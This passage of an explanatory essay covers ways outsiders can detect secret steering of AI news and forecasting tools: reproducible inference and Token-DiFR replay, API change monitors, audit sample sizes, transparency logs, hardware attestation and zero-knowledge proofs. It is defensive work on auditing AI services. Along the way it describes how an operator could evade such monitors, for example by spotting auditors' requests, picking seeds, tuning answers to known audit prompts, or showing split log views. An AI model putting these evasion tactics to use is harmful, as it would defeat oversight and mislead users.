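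The obvious objection is that large models are expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, which is more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. DeepSeek's full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several expensive chips. Compression makes the models cheaper to run, but R1 1776 shows that a compressed copy may not behave like the original.

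Advocates reply that not everyone needs a copy. A few universities, newsrooms and companies can examine a model on behalf of millions, much as a small number of programmers check widely used open-source software. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year. Ibrahim also reports that its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. Such wide distribution makes the model very hard to withdraw. The figures don't show how many people have looked for a slant, and most of the downloaders probably never did. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced a hosted version that anyone can chat with, including people without suitable hardware. Its users avoid the cost of hardware but have to trust an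 operator again.

The other objection is that open models are not as good. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, an autumn 2026 report from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that open models trail the best proprietary ones by two to five months and cost about a tenth as much. That delay is short for most purposes, but it describes open models in general, many of which come without their training data. Fully open models, which include that data, are further behind. Olmo 3.1, from December 2025, came close to the Qwen 3 model of similar size, which Alibaba had released in the spring. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Olmo scored 57.5% and Qwen 67.3%. The first version of Apertus scored 27.9%, when guessing would give 25%.

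Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better, but Ibrahim still found that weaknesses on key tasks made it less competitive. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ai2's latest fully open release is smaller still. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for researchers who study how models learn.

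For now, the models that outsiders can check most thoroughly are also among the weakest. A weak model makes more unintentional errors, which can mislead people as badly as deliberate bias and can also make that bias harder to notice. How much this matters depends on the task. Summarising six good articles about a rail strike doesn't require a top model, and a newsroom could reasonably accept a somewhat clumsier summary from a model it controls. But donors who will base a large grant on a forecast mostly need it to be accurate, and few will choose a less accurate tool because they could in principle inspect it.

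## The case for answers that outsiders can reproduce

Published weights protect the public only if the app runs the published model. Reproducible output would let outsiders check this by regenerating an answer from the stated model, documents and settings, or by testing whether those could have produced it.

It would also settle many arguments about screenshots, because a newspaper with a record of the inputs could run the request again.

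Few services offer reproducible output. *BlockLock*, a November 2026 paper on running language models, reports that current systems do not provide it in practice. The reasons mostly do not involve bad intent.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same question should get the same answer every time.

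A language model often gives different outputs when it is run repeatedly on the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 distinct outputs, even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a program starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

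The order of those additions depends on how busy the service is, because a server processes many users' requests together in batches whose size varies with demand. With a large batch, each processor on the chip can work through a whole sum. With a small one, the software may split a sum among several processors to keep them busy, then combine the parts. Both methods are correct, but their results differ in the last digits. Usually this has no effect, because the most likely token is far ahead of the others. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

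*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips (GPUs) can also change answers significantly. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

All this noise is convenient for a captured operator, which can blame it for almost any odd answer.

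### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call being batch-invariant. After the fix, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The repair makes the model slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the original version at about 61.5%. The overhead fell to about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method, which they describe in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Even the lower overhead would noticeably raise electricity costs for an operator with millions of users.

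Engineers have since looked for methods with less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast standard operations and pads batches to a fixed shape, because most of those operations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant code adds overhead to every request, even those that don't need to be repeatable. Their system generates text quickly, verifies it and redoes the parts that fail, so the overhead depends on how much of the traffic must be repeatable. *BlockLock* also applies its protection only to requests that need repeatable results.

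Making answers repeatable only on request makes sense for a software company testing its own product, but it is risky as a safeguard against capture. If only auditors ask for repeatable answers, the operator can identify them by their requests, answer those honestly, and steer the other answers. To prevent this, a news tool would have to make all its public answers repeatable, or choose which ones in a way the operator can't predict.

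Even a batch-invariant system gives identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software. Karvonen and colleagues point out that real services often mix several kinds of chips and software. An outside checker with different equipment therefore needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Checking an answer token by token

Karvonen and colleagues designed such a test, called Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"). It works because computers only imitate randomness. The software that draws the tokens uses a random number generator, which produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With the seed, the verifier can recreate every draw.

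The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the weights, the full prompt and the settings. It feeds the operator's finished answer through its copy and works out, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen next. It does this rather than write its own answer because one different word near the beginning could change the rest. The copy can process all the positions at once, so checking an answer is faster than writing one.

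The calculation at each position is short. Every possible token gets a total:

total = *s* + *T* × *g*

Here *s* is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is a noise value that the seed determines. The token with the highest total wins. (If the noise follows a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.) The verifier then calculates:

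Token-DiFR score = highest total − total of the token the operator delivered

The score is zero when the two tokens match, and it increases as the delivered token falls further behind.

In the earlier example, the model gives "protesters" a probability of 60% and "rioters" 30%. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 and −1.20, can serve as the scores. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise values of 0.5 and 0.7. The totals are then −0.01 and −0.50, so an unaltered system writes "protesters". If the operator secretly adds 1 to the score for "rioters", its total rises to 0.50 and the system writes "rioters" instead. The verifier's copy still gives "rioters" a total of −0.50, which is 0.49 below the total for "protesters".

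Outsiders can tell that "rioters" is the wrong word only because they have the seed. The secret change raises the probability of "rioters" from 30% to about 54%, so it produces such a mismatch under about 24% of seeds.

A single mismatch is weak evidence because rounding can also cause one. When Karvonen and colleagues ran a small Llama model honestly on several hardware set-ups, about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.15. The verifier therefore caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it first measures how high the average gets in honest runs on different hardware.

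#### How well it works

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The main results concern quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. An operator might secretly do this to save money.

The study measures success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random batch of tokens from an altered model gets a higher score than a random batch from an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For compression to 4 bits per weight, Token-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.9993 with 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. A reduction in the precision of the model's working memory took thousands, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect after 10,000 tokens in the hardest set-up.

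These experiments did not test attempts to slant the news. The closest test was a simulated fault in which the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the two most likely tokens with equal probability. An operator who occasionally swaps one plausible word for another would leave similar traces. For one Qwen model, the average score did not reveal this fault when the threshold had to allow for several kinds of hardware. A different statistic, which counted only the rare large scores, separated faulty from fault-free batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens. Narrow steering may therefore be detectable across many answers even if no single answer is conclusive. An auditor could also check the direction of the mismatches, since rounding errors shouldn't consistently favor a loaded word such as "rioters".

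Outside checks can also reveal altered instructions. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served the same Llama model, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Three differed noticeably from the reference. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The outdated format and prompt were harmless, but a prompt edit like the one at xAI in May 2025 would change the model's scores in the same way.

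#### What the operator has to give up

The operator must not choose the seed. Otherwise it could try seeds until the honest model wrote "rioters", which would take about three attempts on average, and then publish that seed as the one it used. Karvonen and colleagues ask providers to let customers set the seed for each request. A public tool could also calculate the seed from the user's question and a random number that someone else publishes.

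At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, so anyone can already check whether a service is running the open model it claims to run. But a dishonest provider could run that model for requests at temperature zero and a different one for all other requests.

The larger obstacle is that the verifier needs the model's weights. The operator of a closed model can use Token-DiFR internally, which would help it catch an insider or intruder, but the public would have to trust its report. The operator could also give an outside auditor a copy of the weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a check that requires sharing only the secret parameters of the model's last layers. In almost any language model, those layers force the outputs onto the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse, which is different for every model and so serves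 as a signature. An auditor with those parameters can tell from the log probabilities for a single token whether the model produced them. Known methods of forging the signature are impractical for large models.

This signature identifies only the model's final layers. If the operator added a slanted system prompt or retrained only the earlier layers, the outputs would still lie on the same ellipse. Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify the whole computation without revealing the weights, but they are still far too slow for a public service.

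### Watching a closed model for changes

People outside the company can still ask a closed model the same questions repeatedly and see whether its behaviour changes, even if they don't know what the model is.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers. In their main experiment, they collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from a reference model. They then counted the positions at which pairs of answers had different tokens, to test whether answers from different sets differed more than answers from the same set. The median power was 77.4%, meaning that the test typically caught about three in four altered models. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 did not match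 the weights Meta had published.

They also retrained a Llama model on computer code and found that the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Retraining a model on one subject tends to slightly change its output on everything else. So if an operator retrains a model to favor the railway company, an outsider may be able to detect the change without asking about trains.

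#### One letter every hour

Log probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used to find 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, is much cheaper. The monitor sends the single letter "x" and receives the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Rounding makes these vary slightly between requests, so the monitor repeats the request several times and averages the values for each token.

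To compare two periods, it takes the change in each token's average log probability, ignores the sign, and averages the changes across tokens. Suppose one token's average went from −1.20 last week to −1.50 today, and another's went from −2.00 to −1.90. The changes are 0.30 and 0.10, so the result is 0.20.

Whether 0.20 is a large difference depends on how noisy the service is. A permutation test can check this without assuming the noise has a particular shape. The monitor repeatedly mixes all the readings, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the result. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.20 or more, the original difference is unlikely to be noise.

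Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some had received a single step of further training, and others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to them. They compared it with Gao and colleagues' test and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | What the monitor reads | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
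|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Whether the answers are correct | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 at the time. At 14 cents a year per model, a student could afford to monitor the whole industry, but most endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, didn't return the log probabilities this requires. Only 23% did. Companies have a reason to withhold them, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal design. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token request there but not on OpenAI's own service.

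In real use, the monitor needs a high threshold for reporting a change, because there is no known right answer to check it against. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's readings with the next day's and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. By this standard, endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times a year. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints. But someone who changed a model slowly, in small steps, might stay below such a threshold, so a monitor should also compare today's readings with those from a year ago.

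#### Detectors from 2026

Newer methods need only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, most inputs always get the same first token, even after a small change to the model. On a tied input, the rounding noise that prevents exact reproduction makes the reply alternate between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing and the change can be detected.

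Such inputs are fairly easy to find. The researchers tried very short inputs three times each and kept those that got different replies. They found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On a larger version of the earlier benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. They then watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

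An operator that knows about these odd, short inputs could recognise them and give the old replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts and accumulates evidence over time, so the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as it has enough. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks models questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourite answers. Bruckner collected one-word answers in four languages from 165 models, for about $0.21 per model. The answers could verify a model's identity with an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors.

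With an error rate of 7.3%, a monitor that checked 100 honest services would wrongly suspect about seven. Its results are therefore good enough for deciding which services to examine more closely, but not for accusing anybody. The questions are also easy to rephrase and look like ordinary traffic, so an operator would struggle to give them special treatment.

### How many answers someone would have to check

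All the change detectors look for a difference in the model as a whole. A careful operator would leave the model unchanged and alter only some of its answers, such as those about one company. A test prompt like the letter "x" would still get the same reply, so finding the alterations requires checking answers to questions that users actually ask.

Suppose the operator alters a share *f* of all answers and an auditor checks *n* answers at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is:

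1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of answers altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 |

The last row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect. As a rule of thumb, the auditor needs about 3 divided by *f* checks. This number doesn't depend on the size of the service, so 2,995 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. The computing is also inexpensive. At 500 tokens each, 2,995 answers total about 1.5 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating a million tokens at a few dollars. Any documents the model had to read would add to the cost.

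The auditor can detect tampering with far fewer checks by choosing which subject to test. If the operator alters every answer about the rail strike, checking a single answer about the strike is enough to find the tampering. If one question in 10,000 is about the strike, an auditor who samples all traffic at random would have to check almost 30,000 answers to be likely to find an altered one.

The calculation makes two generous assumptions. The first is that a check always recognises an altered answer. If it recognises only half of them, the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299 when 1% of answers are altered. Results from October show how badly this assumption can fail. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The audit uses the advertised model's weights to find answers that this model would have been unlikely to write.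 If 10% of 200 requests go to the substitute, the sample will contain about 20 substituted answers on average, and almost certainly at least one. The audit raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but it never did in one setting where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model.

That audit had to be insensitive because honest providers also differ in their temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts. When older methods were adjusted to tolerate the same variation, they caught nothing at 10%. An operator that discloses its settings and seed removes most of this uncertainty, which is the main advantage of Token-DiFR over tests that use only text.

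False alarms are a problem too. A check that wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000 would produce about three false alarms in 2,995 checks. The auditor would have to recheck each flagged answer, preferably on the same type of hardware the operator uses, before saying anything in public.

The other assumption is that the operator can't tell checks from ordinary use. If it slants answers only for undecided voters in one region, an auditor in another city could run a million checks and find nothing. Token-DiFR can avoid this problem because it works on answers that already exist. Voters could donate the answers they received, together with the seeds, so the operator would have to decide whether to cheat before knowing which answers would be checked. This only works if the operator can't rewrite its records afterwards, so they need tamper-evident storage. Voters would also have to share their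 questions, which may be private.

### Innocent changes, and steering without a change

A detected change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove steering. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI attaches to its replies to indicate which configuration produced them. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, even those containing a fixed date, referred to a stable configuration. If every change triggered a public alert, people would soon ignore the alerts.

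Honest operators have their own reason to support monitoring, because some changes are faults they would want to know about. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention errors in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. After an alarm, a useful next step is to put contested questions to the new version and compare its answers with saved ones from the old version. The comparison may show that the answers differ only in spelling, or that they differ in what they say about one government.

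An operator could prepare for the questions auditors are known to use. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes its system, then tunes the new version to give the old answers to those questions. New questions would help auditors detect the change, but only if someone has saved the old model or its answers to them.

If a tool was captured before anyone began monitoring it, monitoring will show no change, because the first recorded answers were already slanted. Replaying its answers doesn't reveal the slant either. Token-DiFR can show that an answer came from the stated model with the stated prompt, but if the model has a hidden objective in its weights, the slanted answer will still pass. The check does establish that the answer came from what the operator published, which other people can then study.

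### Live news and saved documents

Answers based on the day's news are the hardest to reproduce because their sources keep changing. By evening, a railway company may have reworded its morning statement, a newspaper may have updated its article and a search engine may have reordered its results. Anyone who then repeats the question will get a different summary, even if nobody has tampered with the tool.

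The operator would therefore have to save the exact text of each document the model read, in the original order, along with the search queries and the time. This doesn't take much space. The forecast about respiratory infections described earlier drew on 212 sources, which would fill about 2 megabytes at 10 kilobytes of text each. Permission may be a bigger problem, since publishers might not want the operator to give strangers full copies of their articles.

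Tools that work in several stages need more records. For a forecasting system like Cassi AI's, in which one model combines the forecasts of several others, a verifier would need the inputs, settings and seed for every stage. If the operator saved these records only for the last stage, the verifier could confirm that the final model turned the other forecasts into 7%, but not that those forecasts were genuine.

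With a complete snapshot, an outsider can check whether the model summarised its documents as the stated system would have, but not whether the operator interfered with the choice of documents. If the operator has removed one news agency from the search index, the snapshot will be accurate and the replay will match token for token, but the summary will still leave out what that agency reported. To notice the omission, the outsider needs a list of the documents the tool found and rejected, and the results of an independent search made at about the same time.

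## The case for public logs and verified hardware

Replaying an answer is useful only if the operator's records are genuine. An operator that can rewrite them could invent a list of rejected documents, or claim that a biased prompt went live only after the election. A transparency log guards against this. It is a public record that the operator can add to, but nobody, including the operator, can remove or alter an old entry without being detected.

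### How a log makes tampering visible

Logs depend on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has the original file's hash can check whether a copy is identical to it.

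A Merkle tree lets a reader check one entry in a log without downloading the hash of every entry. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, it goes from eight hashes to four, then two, then one. If someone alters entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the date and the number of entries, so the operator can't later deny having published that version.

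To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and compares the final hash with the signed root. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log with a million entries has 20 levels, since 2 to the power 20 is 1,048,576, so its proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of text. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log for the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the 14 hashes expected from this calculation.

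A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every entry from an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes it together with the saved root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, it could not find a value that would pass this check.

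Web browsers already rely on logs like this. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that address. An authority that made a mistake or was hacked could certify an impostor's key without the bank knowing. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that a bank can watch for certificates issued in its name that it never requested. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

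Apple decides which of these logs its devices accept, and it does not allow a log to show conflicting versions to different parties. A log may issue a signed promise to include a certificate before adding it, but it must add the certificate within 24 hours. A news tool would need a shorter limit. xAI's "white genocide" edit of May 2025 affected replies for only several hours, so a log with a 24-hour limit might not have listed the edit until it was over.

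### Split views and the witnesses who expose them

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to auditors and the other to undecided voters. Both would pass every inclusion and consistency check, because each is a valid log by itself. Beshane (2026) describes a log for AI decisions in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* and acknowledges this limit. Without an outside witness, an auditor can establish that the log they have seen is intact, but not that it is the only one.

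People can expose a split view by comparing roots. If a voter and an auditor hold different roots for the same number of entries, and both roots are signed with the operator's key, they have proof that the operator cheated. A newspaper could print the two roots and their signatures, and any reader could check them without trusting the newspaper.

Users won't compare roots by hand, so independent witnesses, such as a university, a press association and a foreign regulator, have to do it for them. Each witness keeps the latest root it has seen. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. The user's app rejects any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

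If the app requires *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, an operator needs *k* signatures on each of two conflicting roots to get both accepted, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. If the app requires three signatures out of five, one corrupt witness may be enough. Requiring four out of five forces the operator to corrupt three witnesses, but the log will stall whenever two are offline at once.

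Witnesses only compare hashes, so they don't need to understand AI or read anything confidential. Cloudflare, an American internet company, already does similar work for WhatsApp by checking the proofs from the log of WhatsApp users' encryption keys.

### What a sensemaking tool should log

The log should cover every layer at which the operator could steer the answers.

| What the operator logs | Form | What an investigator could learn |
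|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hash | When the model changed |
| System prompts, including versions for particular groups of users | Full text | The wording and date of every edit |
| Sources the tool can search | Full text | Whether the operator dropped a news agency |
| Rules for ranking and filtering documents | Full text, or a hash if the rules are a trained model | When the order of documents changed |
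| Answers and the documents behind them | Commitment | Whether the operator rewrote a record |
| Forecasts | Commitment, opened after the event | Whether the forecast really came first |

A log like this would have helped explain why Grok's answers about Musk became softer in April 2025, the one Grok case whose cause remains unknown. Reporters could have checked xAI's statement that the prompt had not changed and seen whether the weights had changed instead.

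Part of this already exists. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review of WhatsApp's message summaries, describes a log that Cloudflare keeps of signed software images and of hashes of the model's prompts. A hash reveals that a prompt has changed but not its new wording, so a news tool should publish the text of its prompts.

A commitment is a published hash of something the operator will reveal later. If the forecast is a short answer like "7%", anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. So the operator adds a long random number to the forecast before hashing it, and reveals both after the event. It must also commit to only one forecast per question at a time. Otherwise it could log 7%, 20% and 60%, and later reveal only whichever looked best.

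Users also need a way to prove that an entry should exist. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt with each decision, and anyone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry. Making the system wait until the record was on disk before replying raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, which no reader would notice, but it also cut the test computer's capacity from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. A large service would have to save answers in groups or divide them among many logs.

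### Private conversations

Few people would want their chatbot questions in a public log. *VCT*, short for "verifiable conversation transcript" (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), proposes a system in which the public sees only hashes and signatures.

The system hashes each question and answer together with the model's settings, any attached files, the time and the hash of the previous exchange, so nobody can change an early answer without changing every later hash. If the user edits a question or asks for a new answer, the chain branches and keeps the old version. The last hash of each branch goes into a Merkle tree for that conversation, and the root of each conversation's tree goes into a tree for the whole account. The user and the server sign the account tree's root. When the user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its root with a marker derived from the old root, so the text can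 disappear without leaving an unexplained gap.

Both signatures are necessary because a user could invent an outrageous answer, and a company could edit its copy of a real one. The user's phone and laptop also compare signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the server has shown them incompatible histories, the signed roots prove it.

To share part of a conversation, the user and server sign a separate chain that contains only the chosen exchanges. A voter could use this to give a newspaper one suspicious answer. Without seeing the rest of the account, the newspaper could confirm that nobody had altered the answer. In a prototype, the main cryptographic operations took at most a few milliseconds. For 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added about 190 bytes of storage, or 0.9%.

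VCT compares one user's devices only with each other. If the operator slants every answer for voters in one region, each voter's devices will show matching answers, and somebody would have to collect answers shared by users in several regions to notice the slant.

The system also makes it harder for people to deny what they asked. Xing and colleagues mention *United States v. Rinderknecht*, a criminal case in which an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. People who research dangerous subjects or live under repressive governments may have good reason to prefer a tool that keeps no provable record.

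### Attestation

A log shows which versions the operator registered, but the operator could register one model and run another. Attestation is meant to detect this. It requires a server with a security chip that contains a secret key built in by the manufacturer.

When the server starts, the chip hashes the software before running it. The result, called a measurement, changes if any part of the software changes. Before asking a question, the user's app sends the server a random number. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together, so the operator can't reuse an old signature from when the server was running unaltered software. The app checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement appears in the public log. It sends the question only if both checks pass, encrypted so that only that server can read it.

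The measurement has to cover the weights and the system prompt as well as the program that runs the model. If the program reads its prompt from an unmeasured file, the operator can rewrite the prompt without changing the measurement. Search results come from outside the secure server, so attestation can't show that a search engine left nothing out.

#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced the best-known system of this kind in 2024, to handle requests too complex for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to record the measurements of all the system's code in a transparency log and to publish the software for researchers to inspect. Phones send data only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. Apple's staff can't log in to a running server remotely or load extra code onto it.

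Apple also wanted to prevent an attacker who had tampered with one server from directing a chosen person's requests to it. The phone therefore leaves the user's identity out of the routing information. It proves its right to use the service with a single-use credential that Apple can't link to a person, and another company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address. Apple's routing system, which can't identify the user, then suggests a small group of servers, and only those servers can decrypt the request.

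Apple designed this to prevent data theft, but it would also make a split view harder, because an operator can't easily give journalists and undecided voters different answers if it can't tell them apart. The model still receives the question, though, and someone who asks about a town's mayoral election probably lives there. To exploit this, the operator would have to build the unequal treatment into the logged software or weights, where an investigator might find it.

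Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it. Outsiders would see the new hash immediately but might be unable to examine the software until after an election. Apple also makes the phone, the chip and the server software, so the system protects much better against an intruder or a rogue employee than against Apple itself.

#### What companies offer in 2026

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most sensitive components there need attestation based on security hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so one compromised supplier would not be enough to deceive the phone. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

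Meta's system comes closer to what a news tool would need. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the phone checks each server against a log that Cloudflare runs, whose entries cover model weights as well as programs. Meta first used the system for features such as summaries of unread messages. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes its use for private conversations with Meta's chatbot.

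Two other companies announced changes in September. The Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for businesses, so that Cohere itself cannot see customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company also plans to publish all of the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can check it for leaks. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that Google plans to give its own service a memory that follows users across devices. Even if nobody at Google can read this memory, the model could use anything stored there about a user's politics to tailor its answers.

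All these companies present their systems as protection for users' privacy, and none promises that the answers are free of slant. Still, much of the expensive engineering is done. An operator that already attests its servers could make steering easier to detect by also logging its prompts and source lists in readable form. The secure mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows most language-model requests by less than 7%, according to Zhou and colleagues.

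### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With zero-knowledge proofs, users would not have to trust a chip's manufacturer. The operator publishes a commitment to its weights, then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produce the stated output from the stated input. The operator could not fake this proof without breaking the cryptography. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, so the method would work for closed models.

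Producing the proofs takes a very long time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 100-token summary would take three days. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, which is one run of the calculation that scores possible next tokens. If the operator had to repeat both steps for each of 2,000 tokens, the commitments would take about 23 days and the proofs about 19 more.

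This may overstate how long an audit would take. An operator could perhaps reuse its commitment until the weights changed. One pass over a finished answer can also cover all of its tokens, as in Token-DiFR, the replay test described earlier. If both shortcuts worked, an operator could prove a random sample of 299 answers in about 67 hours. That is the sample size needed in the earlier example of a tool that alters 1% of its answers. But DeepSeek's R1 has about 50 times as many parameters as this Llama model, so proving even one R1 answer would presumably take far longer. For now, attestation is the only one of the two methods that a popular service could apply to every answer.

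### Honest records of a dishonest tool

A captured operator could log everything correctly and still mislead its users. For example, a railway company could buy a news tool, retrain the model on its own press releases and register the new weights. The log would be accurate, the attestation would be valid and every replayed answer would match, but the tool's summaries of a rail strike would now favour the company. Beshane points out that a signature proves only that the holder of a key signed a statement. Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and replayed answers can identify the model but can't show that it is fair.

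The records still make an investigation easier. They give the date the weights changed, so a critic knows which saved answers to compare. If researchers discover the bias two years later, they can use receipts to identify which answers came from the affected version.

Secure hardware could also help outsiders test a closed model. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite designed to keep both the questions and the model's weights confidential. A union could use the same approach to ask the railway's tool about strikes without giving the operator a chance to prepare the answers. If the hash of the tested model matched the one in the public log, the union would know it had tested the model the public uses.

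A log is useless if nobody reads it. Certificate Transparency has an advantage here, because each bank has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its own name. Nobody has quite the same interest in a sentence about a ministry's casualty figures, but some groups would come close. A news agency could automatically search the source list for its own name and get an alert if the operator removed it, and political parties and unions could watch the prompts for their names. One careful reader is enough, because once that reader points out a suspicious line, everyone else can check it.

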